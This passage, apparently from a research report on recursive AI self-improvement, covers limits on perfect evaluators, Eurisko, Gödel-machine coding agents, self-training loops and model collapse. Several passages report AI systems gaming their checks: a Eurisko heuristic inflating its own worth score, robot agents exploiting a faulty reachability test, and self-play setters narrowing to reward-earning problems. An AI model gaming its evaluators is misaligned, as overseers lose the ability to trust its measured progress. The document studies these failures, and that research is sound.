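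They prove that no such evaluator exists, even for a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose a perfect evaluator V exists, and let p be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. Now write q to do the following:

- run V to find out whether it accepts q as a replacement for p
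- output 0 if V accepts q
- output 1 if V rejects q

For this to work, q has to contain a description of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. By the same theorem, a program can print its own source code.

| V's decision | q's output | q's score | V's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts q | 0 | 0, no better than p | accepts a change that is not an improvement |
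| rejects q | 1 | 1, better than p | rejects a genuine improvement |

V is wrong in both cases, so a perfect evaluator cannot exist. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. "Better than p" is one of these undecidable properties. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already listed Rice's theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement. Schmidhuber replied that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited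 number of events in its lifetime.

Moser and colleagues add that an easier task is also impossible. In this task, the evaluator only has to pick one improvement from a list that contains one, instead of judging every proposal, and it may read the code that generates the list. The generator can start the list with a version of q that outputs 0 if the evaluator picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest with copies of p. If the evaluator picks q, q is not an improvement. If it picks anything else or nothing, it misses the only improvement on the list.

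Adding randomness does not make a perfect evaluator possible. If an evaluator flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, another program can try every possible sequence of flips and take the more common answer. That program would be a perfect evaluator, which cannot exist. Keeping the evaluator's code secret makes q harder to write, but if someone found q anyway, the evaluator would still be wrong about it. The theorems do not cover an evaluator that consults a person.

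An evaluator can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. The Gödel machine avoids bad changes by rejecting any change it cannot prove useful. Moser and colleagues show that an evaluator of this type must miss infinitely many improvements. To show that program q is better than program p on their simple score, the machine has to prove that p never outputs 1. If p runs forever, watching it will never settle the question, and no fixed set of axioms settles every case.

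### What bounded tests can guarantee

The guarantees return if the evaluator limits the number of proposals, the time for generating each one and the time for testing it. It can then test every proposal within those limits and pick the first that scores higher than the current program. With B proposals, G steps to generate each and T steps to test each, this takes at most

T + B × (G + T)

steps of simulation, including one test of the current program. The evaluator always finishes, never picks a proposal that fails to raise the test score, and always finds one that raises it if the limits allow. The troublesome q is now harmless. To decide what to output, it would have to run the whole evaluator inside its own test. That takes longer than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

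However, the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this measured score rises at every round while the true score, with no time limit, falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Round | Correct in time (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | All correct answers (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
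| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer but introduces a wrong answer on another task. The evaluator doesn't detect the loss because it stops before the slow answers arrive. None of the programs in the series involves self-reference or deception. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

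The damage in this example is limited. An answer that is correct within the time limit is also correct without one, so the true score can never be lower than the measured score. By round 5 the two are equal, and any further rise in the measured score would also raise the true score above 5. Real tests often lack this protection because a system may find a way to pass without doing the task, and some evaluators are much easier to fool than others.

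### Can a program produce something more complex than itself?

Yampolskiy's catalogue of obstacles also includes an argument that would apply to self-improvement by any method: a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a program, K, is the length of the shortest program that would print it. If p prints q without receiving any input, then

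K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the length of a fixed instruction to run p. Anyone who has p can get q by running it, so q needs hardly any further description.

The same reasoning applies to a long series of rewrites. Anyone can reconstruct version n from the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A million generations of self-improvement therefore add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy cites a proof of this kind by Matt Mahoney and concludes that such a system would gain very little knowledge in practice.

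The bound is correct, but algorithmic complexity does not measure capability, because it ignores how long a program takes to run. For example, AlphaGo Zero's training code, the rules of Go and a record of the random numbers used in training would be enough to reproduce the trained program, so the trained program is hardly more complex than that starting material. Yet the computation done in training improved its play from almost random to far better than any person's. A long string of random digits, by contrast, has high algorithmic complexity but no abilities.

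Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, has a short definition but needs unlimited computing power. If great intelligence can have a short description, the difficulty is finding a version that runs on a practical amount of computing power.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem and rewrites itself so that it can. The rewriting was then a step in solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption. But this argument counts a program as already able to do anything it might eventually learn to do. The contradiction disappears with a time limit, because the rewritten program may solve the problem within an hour when the original could not.

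The complexity bound also assumes that the program receives nothing from outside. If it receives data d, the bound rises by up to about K(d), so a system that runs experiments or reads new documents can gain as much information as it collects. Without input, a program could still discover new theorems by computing for longer, but it could not find out who won yesterday's election. The bound therefore supports Benthall's point that outside data is needed.

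### Does a system need to understand itself?

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He thought machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build more and more complex machines. His self-reproducing machine contained a description of itself. It followed the description to build a new machine, then gave the new machine a copy of the description.

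Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI. A system above the threshold has a usable description of itself, simulates its own operation for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and changes its code. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and with suitable evaluation and modification steps they match the Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that no system can keep improving itself recursively without this structure. They think current language models fall short, partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings.

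These programs do not show that other kinds of system would fail. A language model may have little insight into how it works, but an AI agent with access to the model's code and weights can change them, run the new version and measure the result. Natural selection improved brains without understanding them. Zhang and colleagues also accept that a system above the threshold might not get better, because improvement depends on how well it evaluates and modifies itself. Self-understanding could make improvements easier to find, but there is little evidence of a sharp threshold.

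Yampolskiy raises the opposite worry that a system could lose its understanding of itself as it improves. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and each gain in intelligence might make a system so much more complicated that it would need an even larger gain to understand itself. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. This would be a form of rising recalcitrance, but Yampolskiy gives no measurements of it. He also argues that a system simulating itself would need all its memory for the simulation and have none left to record the result. An AI system could avoid that problem by running a copy of itself on another computer.

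### What the theorems imply about speed

Several other obstacles in Yampolskiy's catalogue would act in different ways, and most have a plausible answer:

| Obstacle | How it would act | Why it might not slow progress much |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on computation | ceiling | they are far above present computers |
| Tasks with a known perfect solution, such as checkers | ceiling on that task | other tasks remain |
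| Problems too hard to solve exactly | ceiling on exact answers | approximate answers can still improve |
| Gains in one ability that reduce another | rising cost | different programs can specialise |
| Small errors that build up over generations | rising cost | better systems may find and fix more of them |
| Endless postponement, if a change is equally good later | delay | waiting costs something if time is limited |

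Yampolskiy thought that present systems were probably very far below the upper limits, so an improving system could still become superintelligent by human standards.

The theorems about proof and evaluation rule out an evaluator that is right about every possible program, but they don't give a rate of progress. An imperfect evaluator could still accept a thousand real improvements in a row. Moser and colleagues state that their results do not imply that self-improvement is impossible. The system may never propose the programs that its evaluator misjudges, although it becomes more likely to do so if it learns to predict what the evaluator will accept.

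Self-improvement can also stop for reasons unrelated to these theorems. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. It might gain 20 per cent the first time and 3 per cent the second, then soon find nothing more to change. It would have run out of improvements it could make, even if it could evaluate every one of them correctly.

The need to test changes could still slow an intelligence explosion considerably. A developer with a thousand computers can test a thousand proposals at once, but if the value of a change becomes clear only after 100 days of operation, extra computers do not shorten the wait. Ten generations take ten days to test if each needs one day, but 1,023 days, or nearly three years, if the first test takes one day and each later test takes twice as long as the one before. The developer could use shorter tests, but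 would then risk accepting changes that raise the measured score while making the system worse.

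## Agents that rewrite their own code: from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The self-improving programs that researchers have built keep changes that do well in tests, without requiring proof that the changes are useful. This avoids the slow search for proofs, but the program still has to generate good changes, and the tests have to distinguish them from bad ones.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko in the early 1980s. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any idea that has proved useful. It stored heuristics in the same format as the ideas they applied to, so heuristics could also modify one another. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

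In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet of spaceships that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Lenat had gone through its results each night and removed the weak ones, and he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win. Eurisko's scores for its heuristics were easy to inflate. One new heuristic reached nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

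In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why such programs slow down. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had rediscovered many mathematical ideas by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often gave another sensible idea. Once the definitions became long, most changes produced nonsense. Heuristics took even more code to write, so Lenat gave Eurisko a special language in which small changes were again likely to make sense, but this only postponed the problem. Recalcitrance rose because good changes became rare among those the program could generate. Lenat came to think that the program lacked everyday knowledge, and he began a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down by hand.

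### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A language model has read enough code to suggest sensible changes even to a long program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one to build a coding agent that edits its own harness, the code, prompts and tools around the model. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, view files and replace a whole file at a time. Each round then went as follows:

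1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt another 140.
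5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

where the score is the share of tasks solved. If neither has children, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth of them. By the time it has nine working children, that advantage has gone. The rule therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones. This helped in practice, because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored below its parent.

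The underlying language model never changes. Neither do the benchmark, the diagnosis step or the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents.

### What self-editing added

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts removed:

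| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one of those attempts. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a smaller gain than on the subset used to guide the search.

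Without an archive, one bad edit could spoil everything that came after it, and the system made almost no progress. When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the full system's 30 points, so most of the gain did not depend on agents becoming better editors. The other 11 points may have, but the comparison is unequal because the full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without self-editing and the version without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

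The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about half of the 80 new agents got past the first 10 tasks, so testing probably took up most of the budget.

### When a weaker model edits itself

An earlier experiment shows how much depends on the language model. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

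With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods, such as keeping several promising candidates at once. One improved version also beat the original on five other kinds of problem without further changes.

The improver got worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3 per cent or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong, and some kinds of change that did little damage to a short puzzle solution broke the longer improver. GPT-3.5 was poor at improving the improver even though the original improver had scored slightly higher on the puzzle with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, 65 per cent against 61.

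These results suggest that self-editing does more harm than good below some threshold of ability. By 2026, much smaller models had passed that threshold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised an open 35-billion-parameter model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only the harness. Instead of working from one failure at a time, the system looks for a weakness that shows up in several failures, or compares two agents from different lineages on the same task.

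### Choosing better parents and better evaluators

The Huxley-Gödel Machine of late 2025 changed how the search chooses parents. An agent's own score is a poor guide to its descendants' performance, so the system pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 120, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 72 of 120. A has the higher score, but B is the better parent because B and its descendants have solved 53 per cent of their tasks, compared with 39 per cent for A and its descendants.

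Reported scores have risen with each design. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench for the Darwin machine, 56.7 for the Huxley machine and 78.3 for the Mendel machine. The three machines used different language models and different subsets of the benchmark, so these figures do not show how much the search methods improved.

Other successors let the system change more of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces its changes. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, went further and let the search replace its own evaluator. An evaluator that changes freely could simply become more lenient, so they limited when and how it can change:

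- The search runs in stages, and one evaluator judges all the agents within a stage.
- New evaluators develop alongside the agents. At the end of a stage, one of them takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers.
- The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different judges are not comparable.

Iacob and colleagues tested the design on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, with the GPT-6 Astra model. The coding agent still had to pass the benchmark's own tests, but the search also used an evolving code reviewer. In both searches, the model that edited the agents' code worked at high reasoning effort, but the agents attempted the tasks at low effort, meaning that the model did little thinking before it answered. The table gives the share of unseen tasks solved:

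| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Evolved with a fixed evaluator | Evolved with a changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents, while the other search kept improving. But the better harness added 13.3 points at low effort and only 2.7 at high effort. Much of what the search discovered seems to have done work that the model could do itself with more thinking.

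The evidence is weaker where no objective test exists. An agent that evolved to write mathematical proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system, but the judging panel included an evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

### A robot that never reached the top shelf

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement has worked best where answers are easiest to check. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, tried it in a harder setting, a simulated kitchen. Coding agents studied a robot's failures, wrote new skills or installed extra models, and kept the changes that passed tests in the simulator. After 123 rounds over several weeks, the robot had never completed its main task, which was to put mustard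 and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

The agents did make useful discoveries. After the evaluator reported that the condiments were out of view, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, repaired a bug in it and gave the robot a working search skill.

The top shelf was harder because the robot's vision models could find shelves but could not identify the top one. The agents wrote rules about edges and recesses to compensate, but these grew to about 3,000 lines without becoming reliable. A model trained on both images and language identified the right shelf in all four views that Wang tried. The agents installed models of this kind only after a person suggested it, and the robot never used them.

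The length of the task also hid improvements. It had about 15 steps, and the effect of improving one of them is

gain in overall success = chance of reaching the step × gain at the step × chance of finishing afterwards

Suppose 5 per cent of attempts reach the grasping step, and 10 per cent of those that pass it finish the task. Raising success at grasping from 50 to 90 per cent then adds 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the overall success rate, or one extra success in 500 attempts. Few tests reached the later steps, so nearly all the accepted changes were to perception, which comes first.

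The evaluator and the agents' records also contained errors. For much of the run, the evaluator counted anything inside a sphere around the robot's arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot exactly at the edge of the sphere, and the grasps that followed failed. The records listed some untried ideas as failures, which discouraged later agents from trying them. People made 113 repairs to the tests, records and instructions, about two for every change the agents got accepted. If that ratio is typical, faster agents would not speed up such a loop much, because it would still have to wait for people to make repairs.

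In round 76 Wang switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6 Astra, though at a lower reasoning effort, and the fridge task still failed. This was one long run without a control, so it cannot show how much each obstacle mattered. Wang also describes ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents achieved near-perfect success on delicate tasks with real robots. ENPIRE has a dedicated component that resets the scene and checks the result, which suggests that the evaluator was a larger obstacle than robotics in Wang's run.

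### Getting better at making improvements

An intelligence explosion requires more than rising test scores. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, define the "improver" as whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and point out that a more capable agent does not necessarily have a better improver. A fixed improver can raise an agent's scores for a long time, but it does not get faster at finding the next improvement and will probably slow down once it has made the easy ones.

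The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that codes better should also edit itself better, because editing a harness is a coding task. This is plausible, but the agents with the highest scores often did not have the best descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed a different way to choose parents.

We cannot tell from the gains in a single run whether an improver is getting better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example with two agents that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, would add 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's. If an old improver works on the first agent and a new improver works on the second, the new one looks eight times better, although the two are equally good. An improver may also be getting better while its gains shrink, because the agent has fewer flaws left to fix.

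Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty per cent tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes, but only 22 per cent ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four tested this fairly, by giving the old and new improvers identical copies of the same agent and the same budget, then comparing the results. An AI assistant did most of the classification and made many mistakes. In a random sample that people checked, the first two figures were 45 and 14 per cent.

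The Self-Taught Optimizer, one of the four, had a good result with GPT-4 and a bad one with GPT-3.5. Another is MetaRSI, in which the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. This is direct evidence that an improver can get better at least once. A study of AIDE² compared an improver the system had discovered with one designed by people. The agents they produced scored 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Nobody has yet shown the gains in improvers themselves growing over many generations, as an intelligence explosion would require.

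Random error in test scores can also look like progress. Suppose a system tries 99 useless changes, each test score contains an independent random error, and the system keeps any change that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will accept about four changes on average, and its recorded score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. For an agent that solves half of 60 tasks, that is about 16 percentage points. The effect is usually smaller in practice because agents face the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. It may still explain part of the gap between the Darwin machine's scores on the Polyglot subset and on the full benchmark.

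### Does the model, the benchmark or the search run out?

When the gains level off, the frozen language model may have reached its limit, the benchmark may have few unsolved tasks left, or the search may have stopped finding good changes. Researchers can find out which by changing the model, the benchmark or the search method while holding the other two constant.

In several of these experiments, the search method limited progress before the model did. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50 per cent, while simpler versions with the same model stopped at about 39 per cent on the same benchmark. On DeepSWE, search with a fixed evaluator stalled at 75.0 per cent, while search with a changing evaluator reached 82.1 per cent with the same model.

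An agent can also get so close to a benchmark's maximum score that it has little left to gain, as the Mendel Gödel Machine did when it reached 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. Chen and colleagues report that the same harness gained more than 42 points on the tasks that guided its evolution, but 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Some of the improvement was general, but much of it applied only to tasks like those used to evolve the harness. A harness that the Huxley method evolved for comparison lost 3.4 points on one of the two new benchmarks.

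Replacing the model gives mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench harness, the score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent. The newer model scored only 19.0 per cent in the starting harness, so its high score depended on the better harness. On Polyglot, however, the harness that had evolved with a smaller model raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. In the robot's kitchen, a newer model made no visible difference because the evaluator and the available tools limited performance.

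A frozen model must eventually limit how much a better harness can help, since no harness can make it solve every problem. These experiments do not show where that limit is, because the search usually ended or the benchmark was saturated before the agents reached it. Gains on DeepSWE shrank at higher reasoning effort, which suggests that part of a harness's benefit disappears once the model can do the same work itself. The next step would be to let the agent retrain its own model, but Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because of the computing power required.

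## Language models that train on their own output

A developer can retrain a language model itself instead of improving the harness around it. Developers have a strong reason to train the model on its own output, because the supply of human text is growing too slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that people may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is already better than they are. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed.

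### How the loop works, and why its gains shrink

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the loop behind most self-training methods:

1. The model generates many answers to each question.
2. The same model scores the answers.
3. The developer discards the answers with low scores.
4. The model trains on the rest, which makes it more likely to give answers like them.
5. The new model starts again at step 1.

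They call the gain available in one round the generation-verification gap:

gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all the answers

If retraining copied the kept answers perfectly, the new model would be better than the old one by exactly this amount. The gap is above zero only if the answers vary in quality and the scores separate good answers from bad ones better than chance.

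Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are right, 40 per cent contain mistakes that it can recognise when it checks them, and 20 per cent contain mistakes that it cannot recognise. Each round, the check removes three-quarters of the recognisable mistakes and lets everything else through. If the retrained model reproduces the mix that is left, its answers change as follows:

| Round | Right | Recognisable mistakes | Unrecognisable mistakes | Gain in points |
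|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | |
| 1 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 17.1 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 66.0% | 1.0% | 33.0% | 2.0 |

The share of right answers levels off at 66.7 per cent because almost no mistakes are left that the check can catch. Meanwhile, the mistakes it cannot recognise have become more common. The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues describes a real case in which a model's reward depended on its own confidence, so training favoured the mistakes it was most confident about. A different evaluator that could spot the remaining mistakes would start the gains again.

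Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems for several families of open models, using 128 answers to each problem. The smallest models, such as a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, had no gap under nearly every method of checking. They solved some of the problems but could not identify which ones, whereas larger models could. The larger models' gap, measured as a fraction of the remaining room for improvement, grew by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining.

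When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, however, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. More capable models stopped improving just as quickly. A model that evaluates itself therefore faces steeply rising recalcitrance and then a ceiling set by how well it can check its work.

### Model collapse

A developer could also skip the scoring and train each model on everything its predecessor wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They first trained the model on a collection of Wikipedia text, then had it write a continuation for every passage, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The next generation trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on.

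The researchers tested each generation on real text by measuring its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly. That second experiment also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

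Shumailov and colleagues named the effect model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If one document in a thousand mentions some topic and a model generates a thousand documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none mentions it. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot recover the topic. Errors also build up, and in their experiments the later models wrote some passages that the original would never have produced.

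Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which each generation copies the frequencies it finds in N random samples from the generation before:

expected diversity afterwards = (1 − 1/N) × diversity before

Diversity here means the chance that two random samples differ. It falls by half after 69 generations with 100 samples per generation, and after about 693,000 generations with a million. This random loss would therefore hardly affect a developer that generates very large datasets. Flaws in the model or the training method are a greater danger, because larger samples do not remove them.

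### How much outside information a loop needs

Zenil and colleagues argue that a closed loop has no reason to improve even if it avoids collapse. Suppose a successor R trains to predict the text that its predecessor Q writes. Its average error is

randomness of Q's text + difference between Q and R

Training cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when R is an exact copy of Q. The best this kind of training can do is therefore to leave the model unchanged.

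Outside data can reduce the error in a model that trains on its own output. In the paper's analysis, each round mixes a share α of real data with the old model's output, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. An earlier version of the paper held that the loop must degrade if α shrinks towards zero. The revised version corrects this, because the result depends on how much the real data corrects the error over all the rounds. If the real share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, about 1 per cent of the original error is left after 100 rounds, and the error keeps falling. If the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error never goes away.

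The calculation assumes that the real data always come from the same distribution, that each successor reproduces the mixture exactly, and that nothing selects the better outputs. Developers of practical systems deliberately break the last assumption by using tests, proof checkers or a supply of fresh data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a Go program that generates all its games by playing itself is not a closed loop in their sense, because the rules of Go determine who won. The same goes for a model that writes its own proofs and runs them through a proof checker.

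They conclude that self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", in which the system builds explicit programs, equations or causal models and tests them. A neural network that does this counts as using symbolic model synthesis, and they say that Fable and Astra, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, already incorporate some of it. The argument is therefore sound for pure imitation, but it does not estimate how much the leading systems could improve.

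Training each learner on the previous learner's output does not always degrade the results. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies simplified neural networks in which successive learners can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data. Chen and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that loops with no outside information do degrade, but that no practical system has to run such a loop. Nobody has measured how little outside information is enough to prevent degradation.

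In 2024 the AI researcher Tom Schaul set out the conditions a closed system would have to meet to master any skill. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, its feedback must be informative and match the goal, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity to learn the skill.

Self-play with language models shows how the first two can fail. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and both learn without human examples. This works well where a program can check the answers. But in such systems the problem-setter tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, which leaves the solver little new to learn. One study found that self-play normally collapses unless developers control both which data enter the training set and what the reward depends on.

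### The ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a self-improving system can rely on them:

| Evaluator | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and other formal verifiers | never accept an invalid step | apply only to tasks that someone can state formally |
| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | reliable for whatever they cover | a faulty program can pass |
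| Learned judges, such as a model that grades essays | work on almost any task | are only as good as the judge, and the system may learn to exploit them |
| Self-assessment, such as the model's own confidence | costs almost nothing | easiest to fool |

Even a proof checker cannot confirm every improvement, for the same reasons that limit the Gödel machine, but it does not approve false ones. The survey's finding that self-improvement works best where answers are easiest to check fits this ranking, though Chen and colleagues present it as an observed pattern, not a measured law. Mathematics and coding also differ from other fields in ways unrelated to checking, such as how quickly a model can try again, so ease of checking may not explain the whole pattern.

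If the pattern holds, a shortage of human text matters least in the fields with the best evaluators, because a model can make as many attempts as its developer can afford and the evaluator turns them into training data. Human data are much harder to replace where the only evaluator available is a learned judge.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which revised their own answers ten times in a row without retraining. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Without outside help, the models changed 55 per cent less text in the sixth and seventh rounds than in the first two. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or dropped slightly. When a sequence included one outside check in the third round, such as a single calculation, the amount of change then rebounded by 28 per cent.

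That rebound is weaker evidence than the flat accuracy, since a model can rewrite an answer without improving it. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at finding their own mistakes. The result does agree with Song and colleagues' finding that self-checking in training soon stopped producing gains.

### Training that collapses under a correct reward

Training can be unstable even with a good evaluator. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming problems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward was 1 if a program passed an automatic grader and 0 if it failed. In one run, the share of problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 training steps, but was close to zero by step 200.

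The problems and the grader stayed the same throughout. Shorter runs with different random seeds, and with a smaller model, followed the same course. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows it to a few brittle patterns and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming.

Lin also tested two ways to prevent the collapse, using chains of ten short runs in which each run continued from the one before. With the basic training method, the model ended up solving 11.8 per cent of problems. Stopping each run shortly after the point where the previous one had peaked, and carrying the best version forward, raised this to 22.2 per cent. Training with GRPO, a newer algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, reached 20.7 per cent, but performance still fell by about 17 points from its peak within a typical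 run. Combining the two gave an average of 17.0 per cent, because one of the three chains collapsed in its final run.

These models were small, and the basic method was simple. A developer that regularly saves copies of a model can go back to the best version and lose only the work done since. This kind of collapse therefore adds to the work needed for each improvement but does not limit how far the model can improve, as long as the developer can reliably test which version was best.

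### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Lin's explanation touches on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers try to tell these apart using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In an invented example with 100 problems, the base model, which has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, has a 10 per cent chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 90 per cent chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 per cent of them on average, compared with 10 per cent for the base model. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained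 model solves only 60.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of reversal in several families of models, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new kinds of reasoning.

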